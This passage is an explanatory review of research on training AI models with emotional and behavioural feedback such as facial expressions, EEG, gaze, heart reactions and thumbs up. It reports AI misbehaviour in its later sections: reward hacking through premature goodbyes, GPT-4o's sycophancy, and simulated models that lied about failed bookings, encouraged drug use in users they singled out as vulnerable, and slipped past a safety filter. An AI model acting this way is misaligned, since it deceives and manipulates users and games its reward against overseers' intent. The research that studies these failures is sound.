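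The missing figure greatly affects how reliably a smile indicates pleasure. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers please a reader, who smiles at 19% of them. If the reader also smiles at 10% of the other answers, perhaps out of embarrassment, 66% of the smiles indicate pleasure. If the reader smiles at only 5% of the others, 79% do. In both cases, a developer who relied on smiles would miss 81% of the answers that pleased the reader.

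People also smile for reasons other than pleasure. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which both a delightful task and a frustrating one made people smile. According to the commentary *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, no study fully supports treating the Duchenne smile, which also wrinkles the corners of the eyes, solely as a sign of felt pleasure. Psychologists had once hoped it would identify real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight produced a Duchenne smile, all while interacting with someone, so a rater working alone might feel pleased without producing one.

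The pictures that researchers use can make faces look easier to read than they are. People make the expected face much more reliably when asked to pose an emotion than when they feel it. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, report that two-thirds of psychology and neuroscience studies of facial expression perception between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from just four sources, mostly of posed expressions. They point out that someone who labels a posed face "happy" agrees with other viewers about how it looks, but can't be right about the poser's feelings, because there was no emotion to detect. Software trained on viewers' labels has the same limitation.

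Researchers still disagree about how weak the connection between emotions and facial expressions is. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of only 0.13 for how often emotions occurred together with the complete expressions predicted for them. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that their data showed a substantial association, larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had reported in personality and social psychology. But an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be a poor guide to what one person feels. With a correlation of 0.32, someone who used faces to guess which of two people felt an emotion more strongly would be right about 60% of the time.

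Feeling and expression may be more closely connected when feelings are strong. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* followed players through competitive tennis matches. Within the same player, the correlation between feeling and expression was 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. Few answers about back exercises make raters feel that strongly.

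Cowen and colleagues provide the most useful evidence for a developer, because they compared single faces with averages across many people. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to the videos, and had human raters and a neural network describe the expressions. The correlation between one person's expression and the average feeling a video produced was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. They estimate that using the average expression of a large group would raise these correlations to 0.70 and 0.80.

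These figures may be optimistic for ordinary reading, because the researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively. (Cowen also founded Hume AI, which sells software for interpreting emotional expression.) But the gain from averaging is easy to explain. People react in different ways, and their individual quirks partly cancel out. One American face captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average expression. By the researchers' formula, the average of N faces captures

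1 / (1 + (1 − 0.145) / (0.145 × N))

which is 63% for ten faces. One Japanese face captured only 3.1%, and ten would capture 24%.

Faces could therefore help a developer tell which of two jokes an audience finds funnier, but they are much less useful for telling whether a particular rater was amused, and developers usually have only a few raters for each comparison. Raters' cultures also affect how accurate the measures are. Models trained on American faces did poorly on Japanese ones until Cowen and colleagues put the intensity of expressions on a common scale within each country. Without that adjustment, a developer might conclude that Japanese users enjoyed an answer less when they only showed their enjoyment less.

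### Voice, sweat, heartbeat and pupils

The other bodily measures mostly detect arousal.

| Measure | What the sensor records | What it mainly indicates | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, speed and tone | Arousal, and valence less clearly | Accent, background noise, having a cold |
| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current passes through the skin, which depends on sweat | Arousal | Heat, movement, a deep breath |
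| Heart rate | The time between beats | Arousal or attention | Exercise, posture, caffeine |
| Pupil size | The diameter of the pupil | Arousal or mental effort | Brightness, tiredness |

A raised voice is a fairly good sign of arousal, but people shout from both rage and delight. Software that infers emotion from speech has usually done better with arousal than with valence, although the words themselves can help it tell rage from delight. Researchers often test such software against listeners' opinions of how a speaker sounds, which may not match how the speaker feels. Voice is useful only when people speak to a chatbot, not when they read its answers silently.

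Skin conductance tends to rise when people see something exciting, whether or not they like it. The response usually starts one to three seconds after the event. People typically read about four words a second, so by then they have read another four to twelve words, and it is difficult to identify the phrase that caused the response. Heart rate gives some information about valence, because it usually slows more when people look at unpleasant pictures than at pleasant ones. But it also slows when they pay attention.

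Pupil size is similarly ambiguous, because pupils widen with both emotion and mental effort. In 2008, Margaret Bradley and colleagues found that people's pupils were wider when they looked at pleasant or unpleasant pictures than at neutral ones. Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty showed in 1966 that pupils also widen as people hold more digits in memory. If a rater's pupils widen while they read answer A, the exercises may have alarmed them, or they may be working out how many repetitions to do. Likewise, the wider pupils in the choice-blindness research showed that people had reacted to the swapped pictures, but not whether they minded.

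Combining several bodily measures doesn't fully solve the problem. A 2018 meta-analysis by Erika Siegel and colleagues, covering 202 studies, didn't find a distinctive pattern of bodily changes for each kind of emotion. Iris Mauss and colleagues also found a weak link between bodily measures and reported feelings when people watched a film. These measures work best when a sudden event has an obvious cause, as in the driving simulator where alarmed drivers' pulses helped to train a car.

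### Decoding satisfaction from brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes in a cap to record small changes in voltage on the scalp. The skull blurs the signals, and blinking or clenching the jaw produces much larger voltages than the brain does. Researchers therefore train software called a decoder to find the faint patterns that go with a particular state.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a decoder could use EEG to detect a person's satisfaction with an AI-generated image. Ten people each completed 130 trials while wearing a 64-channel EEG cap. In each trial, the participant read a prompt, looked at the image for three seconds and pressed a button for "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". Participants then evaluated the same image again, and the researchers excluded trials in which the two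 evaluations differed.

The decoder used the two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, so that it wouldn't simply detect the pressing movement. The researchers balanced satisfied and unsatisfied trials, so guessing would be right half the time. The best decoder matched the button press 80.7% of the time.

This is a good result for such a noisy signal, and the decoder did better than chance for all ten participants. However, excluding inconsistent trials made the task easier. If people had been inconsistent in a fifth of trials and the decoder could only guess on those, its accuracy across all trials would be 0.8 × 80.7% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 75%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these trials because uncertain people don't produce a clear signal, but developers often want help with those close calls. Accuracy was also limited without earlier data from the person wearing the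 cap, so each new rater would need a calibration session.

The decoder may have detected a considered judgment shortly before the person reported it, rather than a feeling. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the electrodes over the front of the brain, and least when they removed those over the areas that control movement. They concluded that the decoder used signs of evaluative judgment and of whether the image matched the prompt. Many prompts had requirements that people could check, such as seven ice cubes and three coins, so someone who counted six ice cubes could press "Unsatisfied" without feeling much.

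Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to improve images. When it indicated dissatisfaction, an AI model looked at the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator tried again, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%, though only five people rated them. The EEG signal determined only whether to try again, and the AI model decided what to change without it. Because the comparison was with the first image, it doesn't show how much the EEG contributed. That would require a comparison with the same number of rewrites made without EEG.

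### Brain responses to mistakes

Another EEG measure uses error-related potentials, which are characteristic voltage changes that usually occur within about half a second of noticing a mistake, whether one's own or someone else's. The observer doesn't have to press anything, so a robot could in principle learn from someone who is only watching it.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this response into a reward. A decoder uses two seconds of EEG to estimate p, the probability that the person has just perceived an error. The robot's reward is 1 − p, so a 90% probability gives a reward of 0.1. The robot also receives rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

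The robot arm had to pick up a can from a cluttered table and carry it to a target without hitting anything. Decoder accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions never succeeded, while one given a detailed hand-written reward for following a good path succeeded in 54%.

The arm was simulated, and nobody watched it. The EEG came from an older dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a different robot. The recordings could help train the arm only if a program matched the responses to errors with the arm's own mistakes. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that a robot can learn from error signals about as noisy as real EEG. It doesn't show that the arm would have learned the same thing from people's reactions to its own movements.

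A follow-up by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that a completely uncertain decoder gives no reward or penalty. The researchers multiplied this by a weight and added it to the task reward. The robot succeeded in 22% of attempts without EEG, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and only 14% with a weight of 0.5. The researchers suggest that a larger weight amplified the decoder's mistakes and made the robot too cautious. However, results varied widely between runs, and in the earlier study the largest weight, 0.7, had worked best. A developer would probably have to find a suitable weight for each task by trial and error.

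This method would be harder to use with a chatbot. A robot's collision is obvious, but a reader who doesn't notice a wrong date has no error response. Noticing a mistake is also different from feeling bad about it, since some people enjoy finding other people's typos.

### Where people look and point

Eye trackers record which words people look at and for how long, and a webcam can do this less precisely. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave reward models predictions of how long a reader would spend on each word of an answer. The predictions came from models trained on earlier eye-tracking studies, not from tracking people's eyes as they read the answers. With the best of several versions, one reward model's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one set of human preferences and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another.

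The predictions came entirely from the text, so they contained no information about what any particular rater looked at. They may have helped by giving the reward models general information about which words take longer to read. The two test sets were also small, with 416 and 364 comparisons.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* used real recordings of 59 online workers as they asked chatbots about topics they had chosen. Its dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks. A website recorded the workers' mouse position and, through their webcams, their gaze about ten times a second. In 695 tasks they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

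Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time. With mouse and gaze data, the best model reached 64%. It reached 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data helped more partly because people have to move the mouse over a long answer to scroll through it.

The 64% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Some features may have looked useful only because they happened to fit those comparisons. A model that used every feature reached 61%, which is still an improvement on text alone.

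These signals record attention rather than feeling. The most important features measured how long people spent on each answer, and people who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it. Reading time is therefore useful evidence of preference, but it doesn't show why someone kept reading. The rater with the bad back might spend longer on answer A because its exercises are confusing, and finish B quickly because it is pleasantly clear. A model that learned to increase reading time might then write more confusing answers.

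### What decoding errors do to a reward model

Suppose raters' feelings favour answer A over answer B with a true score gap of 1. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 73% chance that a rater's feelings favour A. The developer can't observe those feelings directly, so they use a decoder that correctly identifies the favoured answer 80% of the time.

The decoder reports A in two situations. The rater's feelings may favour A and the decoder gets it right, or they may favour B and the decoder gets it wrong:

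0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.64

The apparent preference for A falls from 73% to about 64%. Working backwards through the formula, the reward model infers a gap of ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.57. Other levels of accuracy give these results:

| Decoder accuracy | Apparent preference for A | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 70% | 59% | 0.37 |
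| 60% | 55% | 0.19 |

A still beats B, as it did when Wu reversed some of the labels. But with a decoder that is 80% accurate, the developer needs roughly three times as many comparisons to measure the preference as precisely as with a perfect one. Decoding errors also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. A true gap of 3 becomes about 1.2, and even if everyone's feelings favoured A, the inferred gap couldn't exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. An answer people love would score only a little higher than one they like.

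If a developer knows the decoder's accuracy, they can correct for this. The formula is

true preference = 0.5 + (apparent preference − 0.5) / (2 × accuracy − 1)

In the example, it gives 0.5 + 0.14 / 0.6, or 73% again. But the correction works only if the decoder is equally accurate whichever answer people favour.

A face decoder might be less accurate when raters favour one answer than when they favour the other. Suppose people frown with concentration as they read the exercises in answer A, and the decoder classifies many of these frowns as displeasure. It is right 80% of the time when a rater's feelings favour B, but only 50% of the time when they favour A. If 73% of raters' feelings favour A, the decoder's output is A in 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 of cases, or 42%, so B wrongly appears to win. Collecting more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer, and a language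 model trained on the resulting rewards would learn to avoid making people concentrate.

### What the decoder learns to predict

All these calculations assume that researchers can tell when a decoder is right. To do so, they need to know what people really felt, but they usually have to rely on a substitute for that knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues used the satisfaction button. Suppose an EEG decoder detects how much the rater with the bad back liked each answer. If its output showed that the rater liked B, but the rater marked A as better, the researchers would record an error. During training, they would adjust the decoder until it agreed with the button more often, which would remove the information about feeling that made the decoder interesting.

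A decoder trained this way can at best reproduce the stated evaluation. It may sometimes be more consistent than a single button press, because it can learn a person's usual response and is less affected by occasional slips. But it can't show that the person's considered judgment was wrong, or that their feelings differed from it. The mouse and gaze model has the same limitation, since it was trained to predict workers' stated preferences.

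Reproducing a stated evaluation is still valuable when people can't state it themselves. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which can take away the ability to speak or move. A decoder that identifies their evaluations correctly four times out of five could help them greatly, but the ten participants were healthy, so the study doesn't show how well it would work for such users. A decoder could also collect evaluations that people don't have time to give, though a developer whose raters can already press a button has less to gain.

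The alternatives to a button also have problems. If researchers use people's reports of their feelings as the standard, the decoder learns to predict those reports, including any errors caused by politeness or lack of insight. If they use observers' labels, it learns to predict how people look to others. Dawel and colleagues discuss another option, assuming that a sad film makes people sad and a funny one amuses them. This avoids asking participants how they feel, but people react differently to the same film.

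None of these standards is enough alone. A decoder would be more convincing if it agreed with people's reports about strong, uncomplicated feelings, distinguished jokes from bad news, and worked on new people and new material. Even then, it might not work for the mild reactions people have to a chatbot's answers.

### Testing whether affect adds anything

A developer can find out whether a measure of affect is useful by testing whether it predicts later outcomes that matter, such as what people do or whether they regret it, better than ratings alone do. They can do this without settling what people really felt. The neuroforecasting researchers ran this kind of test on crowdfunding projects.

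For a chatbot that gives health advice, the test could work like this:

1. Recruit people with questions of their own, and randomly give each person one of two answers.
2. Record their affect as they read, using a decoder trained on other material and not on ratings of the answers.
3. Ask how the answer made them feel, then ask them to rate it, and ask for the rating again the next day.
4. Some weeks later, find out what they did, how their health has changed and whether they are glad that they relied on the answer.
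5. Use part of the data to build one set of predictions from the ratings and another from the ratings plus affect, and compare them on people whose data played no part in building either.

The comparison with ratings is essential because it shows whether measuring affect improves the prediction of later satisfaction. Suppose that ratings and measured affect each have a correlation of 0.30 with people's satisfaction weeks later, and a correlation of 0.50 with each other. Ratings alone explain 9% of the variation in later satisfaction, and the two together explain 12%. But if affect has a correlation of only 0.15 with later satisfaction, the two together still explain 9%. Affect would seem to predict satisfaction if we looked at it alone, but only because people who feel good about an answer also tend to rate it highly.

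A developer would need about 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 9% to 12% at the usual 5% significance threshold. This is far more than the ten people in the EEG study, but fewer than many chatbot studies recruit.

The second rating is needed because a single rating is noisy, so almost any further measure of the same opinion will improve the predictions. An EEG decoder might add 3 percentage points simply by acting as a second rating, which would be much cheaper to collect by asking again. To show that affect contributes something new, a measure of it has to improve on predictions made from both ratings together.

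The usefulness of affect also depends on which outcomes it predicts. If people who felt comforted by answer B were more likely to spend a week in bed, their feelings would predict their behaviour, but it would be bad to reward answers for producing those feelings. The case for using affect would be stronger if measuring it identified people who rated an answer highly and later regretted following it. The developer could then check whether the simple question about how they felt identified the same people. If it did, the developer wouldn't need a camera or a cap.

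## What models have learned from reactions and usage signals

Developers have already trained large chatbots on reactions such as hearts and thumbs up, which users can send without a camera or a cap. The results show what a model learns when user approval is part of its reward.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts because their meaning is clear, the chatbot's many users supply plenty of them, and they correlate with retention. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

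This is weak evidence that hearts measure lasting satisfaction. A difference of 10 percentage points is 100 times the average of 0.1%. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like chatbots may both send more hearts and come back more often, whatever the replies are like.

To train a reward model, the researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They included extra replies with hearts, so that these made up 10% of the data. The reward model, based on a small Llama model, learned to predict the probability p that a reply would get a heart. The penalty was −ln p for a reply with a heart and −ln(1 − p) for one without.

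Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But a heart, unlike a pairwise label, doesn't compare two answers to the same request. The two replies usually came from different conversations, so the model could do well just by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people send hearts. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

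They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward model at 0.7 and a safety reward model at 0.3, both trained on annotators' comparisons. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, they randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
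|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The researchers put the loss of helpfulness at about 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. A gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. The loss was therefore real but modest, at least by the helpfulness model's scores.

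The evidence that hearts increased is stronger for the larger weight. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the 28% increase, and just under 1% to about 19% for the 9.7% increase.

Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they were barely longer. If someone wants company, a warmer tone may be a real improvement, and annotators working from guidelines could easily undervalue it.

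In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people often send one at the end of a conversation they have enjoyed. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is reward hacking, and it could shorten conversations that people were enjoying.

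A second team at Meta reached a similar view of such signals while developing the characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found these models unsuitable as direct rewards, for several reasons:

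- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the answer that follows it, so the signal favours wordy answers over questions.
- They tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, attract a different proportion of positive reactions from others, so a model can predict reactions from the activity without assessing the reply.
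- A reaction may reflect the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Training a model on whether users continue a conversation can't reward goodbyes, as training on heart reactions can, but it can reward other behaviour that prolongs conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a 2026 analysis, found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it lasted over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already attached to a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway. But training a model to keep people talking could still teach it to send more such messages.

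### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two explanations. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, because users can favour agreeable replies.

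A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds 2. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the reply's overall score by 0.7 points. If further changes shift the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, so training now rewards it even though nobody decided that it should.

OpenAI didn't publish its weights or a test that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. The company also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

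OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers had said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' unease may have been a judgment that they couldn't yet explain, since they had spent a lot of time with earlier models and knew OpenAI's written principles for how a model should behave. The thumbs up probably expressed users' feelings as well, so this was not simply a case of feelings being right where data was wrong.

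OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when trials with users look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight instead, but didn't explain how it would measure it.

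### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already simulated a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, played by another language model. The training made replies that earned a thumbs up more likely and replies that earned a thumbs down less likely.

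At first the models almost always behaved well, but within a few rounds they learned to earn approval in harmful ways. When a booking tool failed, a model told users it had booked their trip, because the simulated users couldn't see the error. When users in a therapy-style chat wanted to return to drugs or violence, it encouraged them. It also agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a minority reward it. Even when only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The descriptions made these users easy to spot by implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting persisted when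 the researchers removed this clue and distinguished the users in other ways.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings but missed a subtler way of avoiding disapproval. The model learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

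Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harm. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

These simulations used small models that are now old, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The simulations therefore don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Later evidence from real users confirms part of the result. The heart experiment produced reward hacking, the GPT-4o update produced sycophancy, and Claude's users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than usual.

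None of this later work shows a deployed model singling out vulnerable people, but such targeting could easily go unnoticed in an average over a million prompts. If a model behaved badly with 2% of users and slightly better than before with the rest, its overall approval rate could rise. To look for targeting, a developer would have to compare how the model treats different kinds of users who ask for the same thing.

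Williams and colleagues also point out an advantage of paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will assess its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. When users give the feedback, the model can learn about them from their messages, and more from memory of earlier conversations.

### Feeds ranked by engagement or by stated preference

Social media companies have trained algorithms on behaviour for much longer than chatbot developers have. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's algorithm in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The algorithm ranked posts by predicting user actions such as replying, reposting or lingering.

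In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then read the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The posts that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). They also left people feeling worse about those opponents. Users said they wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had nevertheless found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

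The researchers then ranked each person's posts by their answers, with "yes" first, "indifferent" next and "no" last, and took the top ten. This hypothetical feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's.

The feed built on considered judgments was less partisan, though mainly because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much as before towards the other side. Such a feed could therefore be both more pleasant and more one-sided. Asking people what they want removes some of the problems of following their behaviour, but people can deliberately choose to hear only from those who agree with them. A chatbot trained on stated preferences could become one-sided in the same way.

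The drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between posts that a reader wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one instead of choosing at random, the feed contained far less hostility towards opponents without becoming more one-sided. The feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter's engagement algorithm had selected. A larger pool might have included posts by opponents that readers wanted to see. Nobody used the hypothetical feed, so the study can't show how people would behave on it.

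Behavioural signals also differ in how well they reflect people's values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. The posts they liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, while those they replied to matched poorly, perhaps because people often reply to argue.

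In code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If X still uses similar weights, part of the mismatch may come from which behaviour it rewards, rather than from rewarding behaviour at all. The evidence on replies is limited, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, and about 7% of those were replies.

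### Adding, limiting or only checking

A developer who wants to use reactions without making them the only goal has several options. The simplest is a weighted sum. Suppose two reward models score the answers about the sore back:

| | Helpfulness score | Heart score | 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (exercises) | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Answer B (rest and sympathy) | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

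B wins because enough charm makes up for worse advice. If the developer lowered the weight on hearts to 0.2 and raised the other weight to 0.8, A would win by 1.6 to 1.4. But training continues to push the model toward higher scores, and an even more charming version of B could win again.

Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts and used weights to control how much each set counted. On the prompts for hearts, the reward was therefore the heart score alone, and the helpfulness model didn't directly penalise a premature goodbye.

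Han and colleagues suggest using a constraint in future, so that the heart score counts only if the helpfulness score is high. If an answer about back pain needed a helpfulness score of at least 1.5, B would fail however high its heart score. The developer could still choose the warmest of the answers that passed. This suits the case for felt reactions well, because tone would decide only between good answers. But they didn't test the constraint, and it would protect users only from faults that the helpfulness model can detect.

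Another way is to combine so many signals that they limit one another. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do next, such as gaining an insight, complaining, ending the session or returning within a few days. They tried different weightings of these predictions in 1,500 simulated conversations, choosing the reply with the highest score at each turn.

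Rewarding long messages from users led to more distress and rumination. The best balanced weighting, which combined 26 signals, increased appreciation and positive feeling without a significant change in distress. Rewarding only agreement produced 95% of that weighting's gain in predicted retention, but users wrote shorter messages and seemed to disclose less. Signs of distress also fell, which could have been mistaken for an improvement in users' mental health.

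In a live test, a chatbot trained with this balanced weighting improved long-term retention and signs of progress in therapy. The researchers didn't measure whether users' symptoms improved, because too few people complete the questionnaires. They note that the chatbot can only help people who return, and that greater use of Ash goes with greater improvement in depression scores. This correlation doesn't show that getting people to return more often makes them better.

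The most cautious option is to keep reactions out of training and use them only to evaluate finished models. Meta's heart model seems well suited to this. Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta hadn't trained on hearts, the model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried the chatbots. Han and colleagues suggest using it, alongside checks on factual accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less.

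Evaluation also selects for whatever earns hearts if a company releases only the models that get more of them, though more slowly than training does. The GPT-4o update shows that popularity can mislead the people who decide on a release. It is safer to investigate a model because its heart score is poor than to release one because its score is good.

Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs up and continued conversations to help rank sample replies, then trained the model on the best ones. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

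### What companies say about engagement

OpenAI and Anthropic both deny that they want to maximise the time people spend with their chatbots. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also said it watched whether people returned, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. When it announced plans for advertising in January 2026, it repeated that it did not optimise for time spent.

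Anthropic's constitution, published the same month, compares the right kind of engagement to going back to a trusted friend because they do us good, not because we feel compelled to. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would remain free of advertising, partly because advertising would give the company an incentive to increase how long and how often people used Claude.

Nie and colleagues at Meta, by contrast, openly aim to increase engagement with their social characters. They report that their most successful updates increased the number of people using the characters by up to 8.8% and the amount of use by up to 19.4%. They also tracked safety and how well the characters followed instructions.

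Outsiders can't easily check any of these statements against what the companies train on. A company can sincerely try not to reward time spent and still reward it indirectly. Han and colleagues didn't train on retention, but they picked hearts partly because people who sent them were more likely to stay. OpenAI's interest in return visits carries a similar risk, although returning is better evidence of value than a long session.

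### Component, timing or pressure

Hearts and thumbs up are often quick emotional responses, but that may not fully explain these failures, because ordinary preference data can reward flattery too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

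Their analysis also shows what happens when training pushes harder. In standard RLHF, the trained model produces a reply with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(β × reward)

where β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how far training favours a high reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose the person with the sore back says that they think a week in bed is best, and the original model agrees in 20% of its replies. If all agreeing replies score the same, and differ by one point from all the others, training changes that 20% as follows:

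| Pressure (β) | Agreeing replies score 1 point more | Agreeing replies score 1 point less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

More pressure produces a larger change in the direction set by the preference data. This can help, as in the right-hand column, where more pressure nearly eliminates the wrong advice. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern when they had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

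They propose reducing the reward for agreeing with false beliefs by just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the left-hand column, taking one point off the reward for each agreeing reply would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The correction also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, much as the booking assistant got past its filter.

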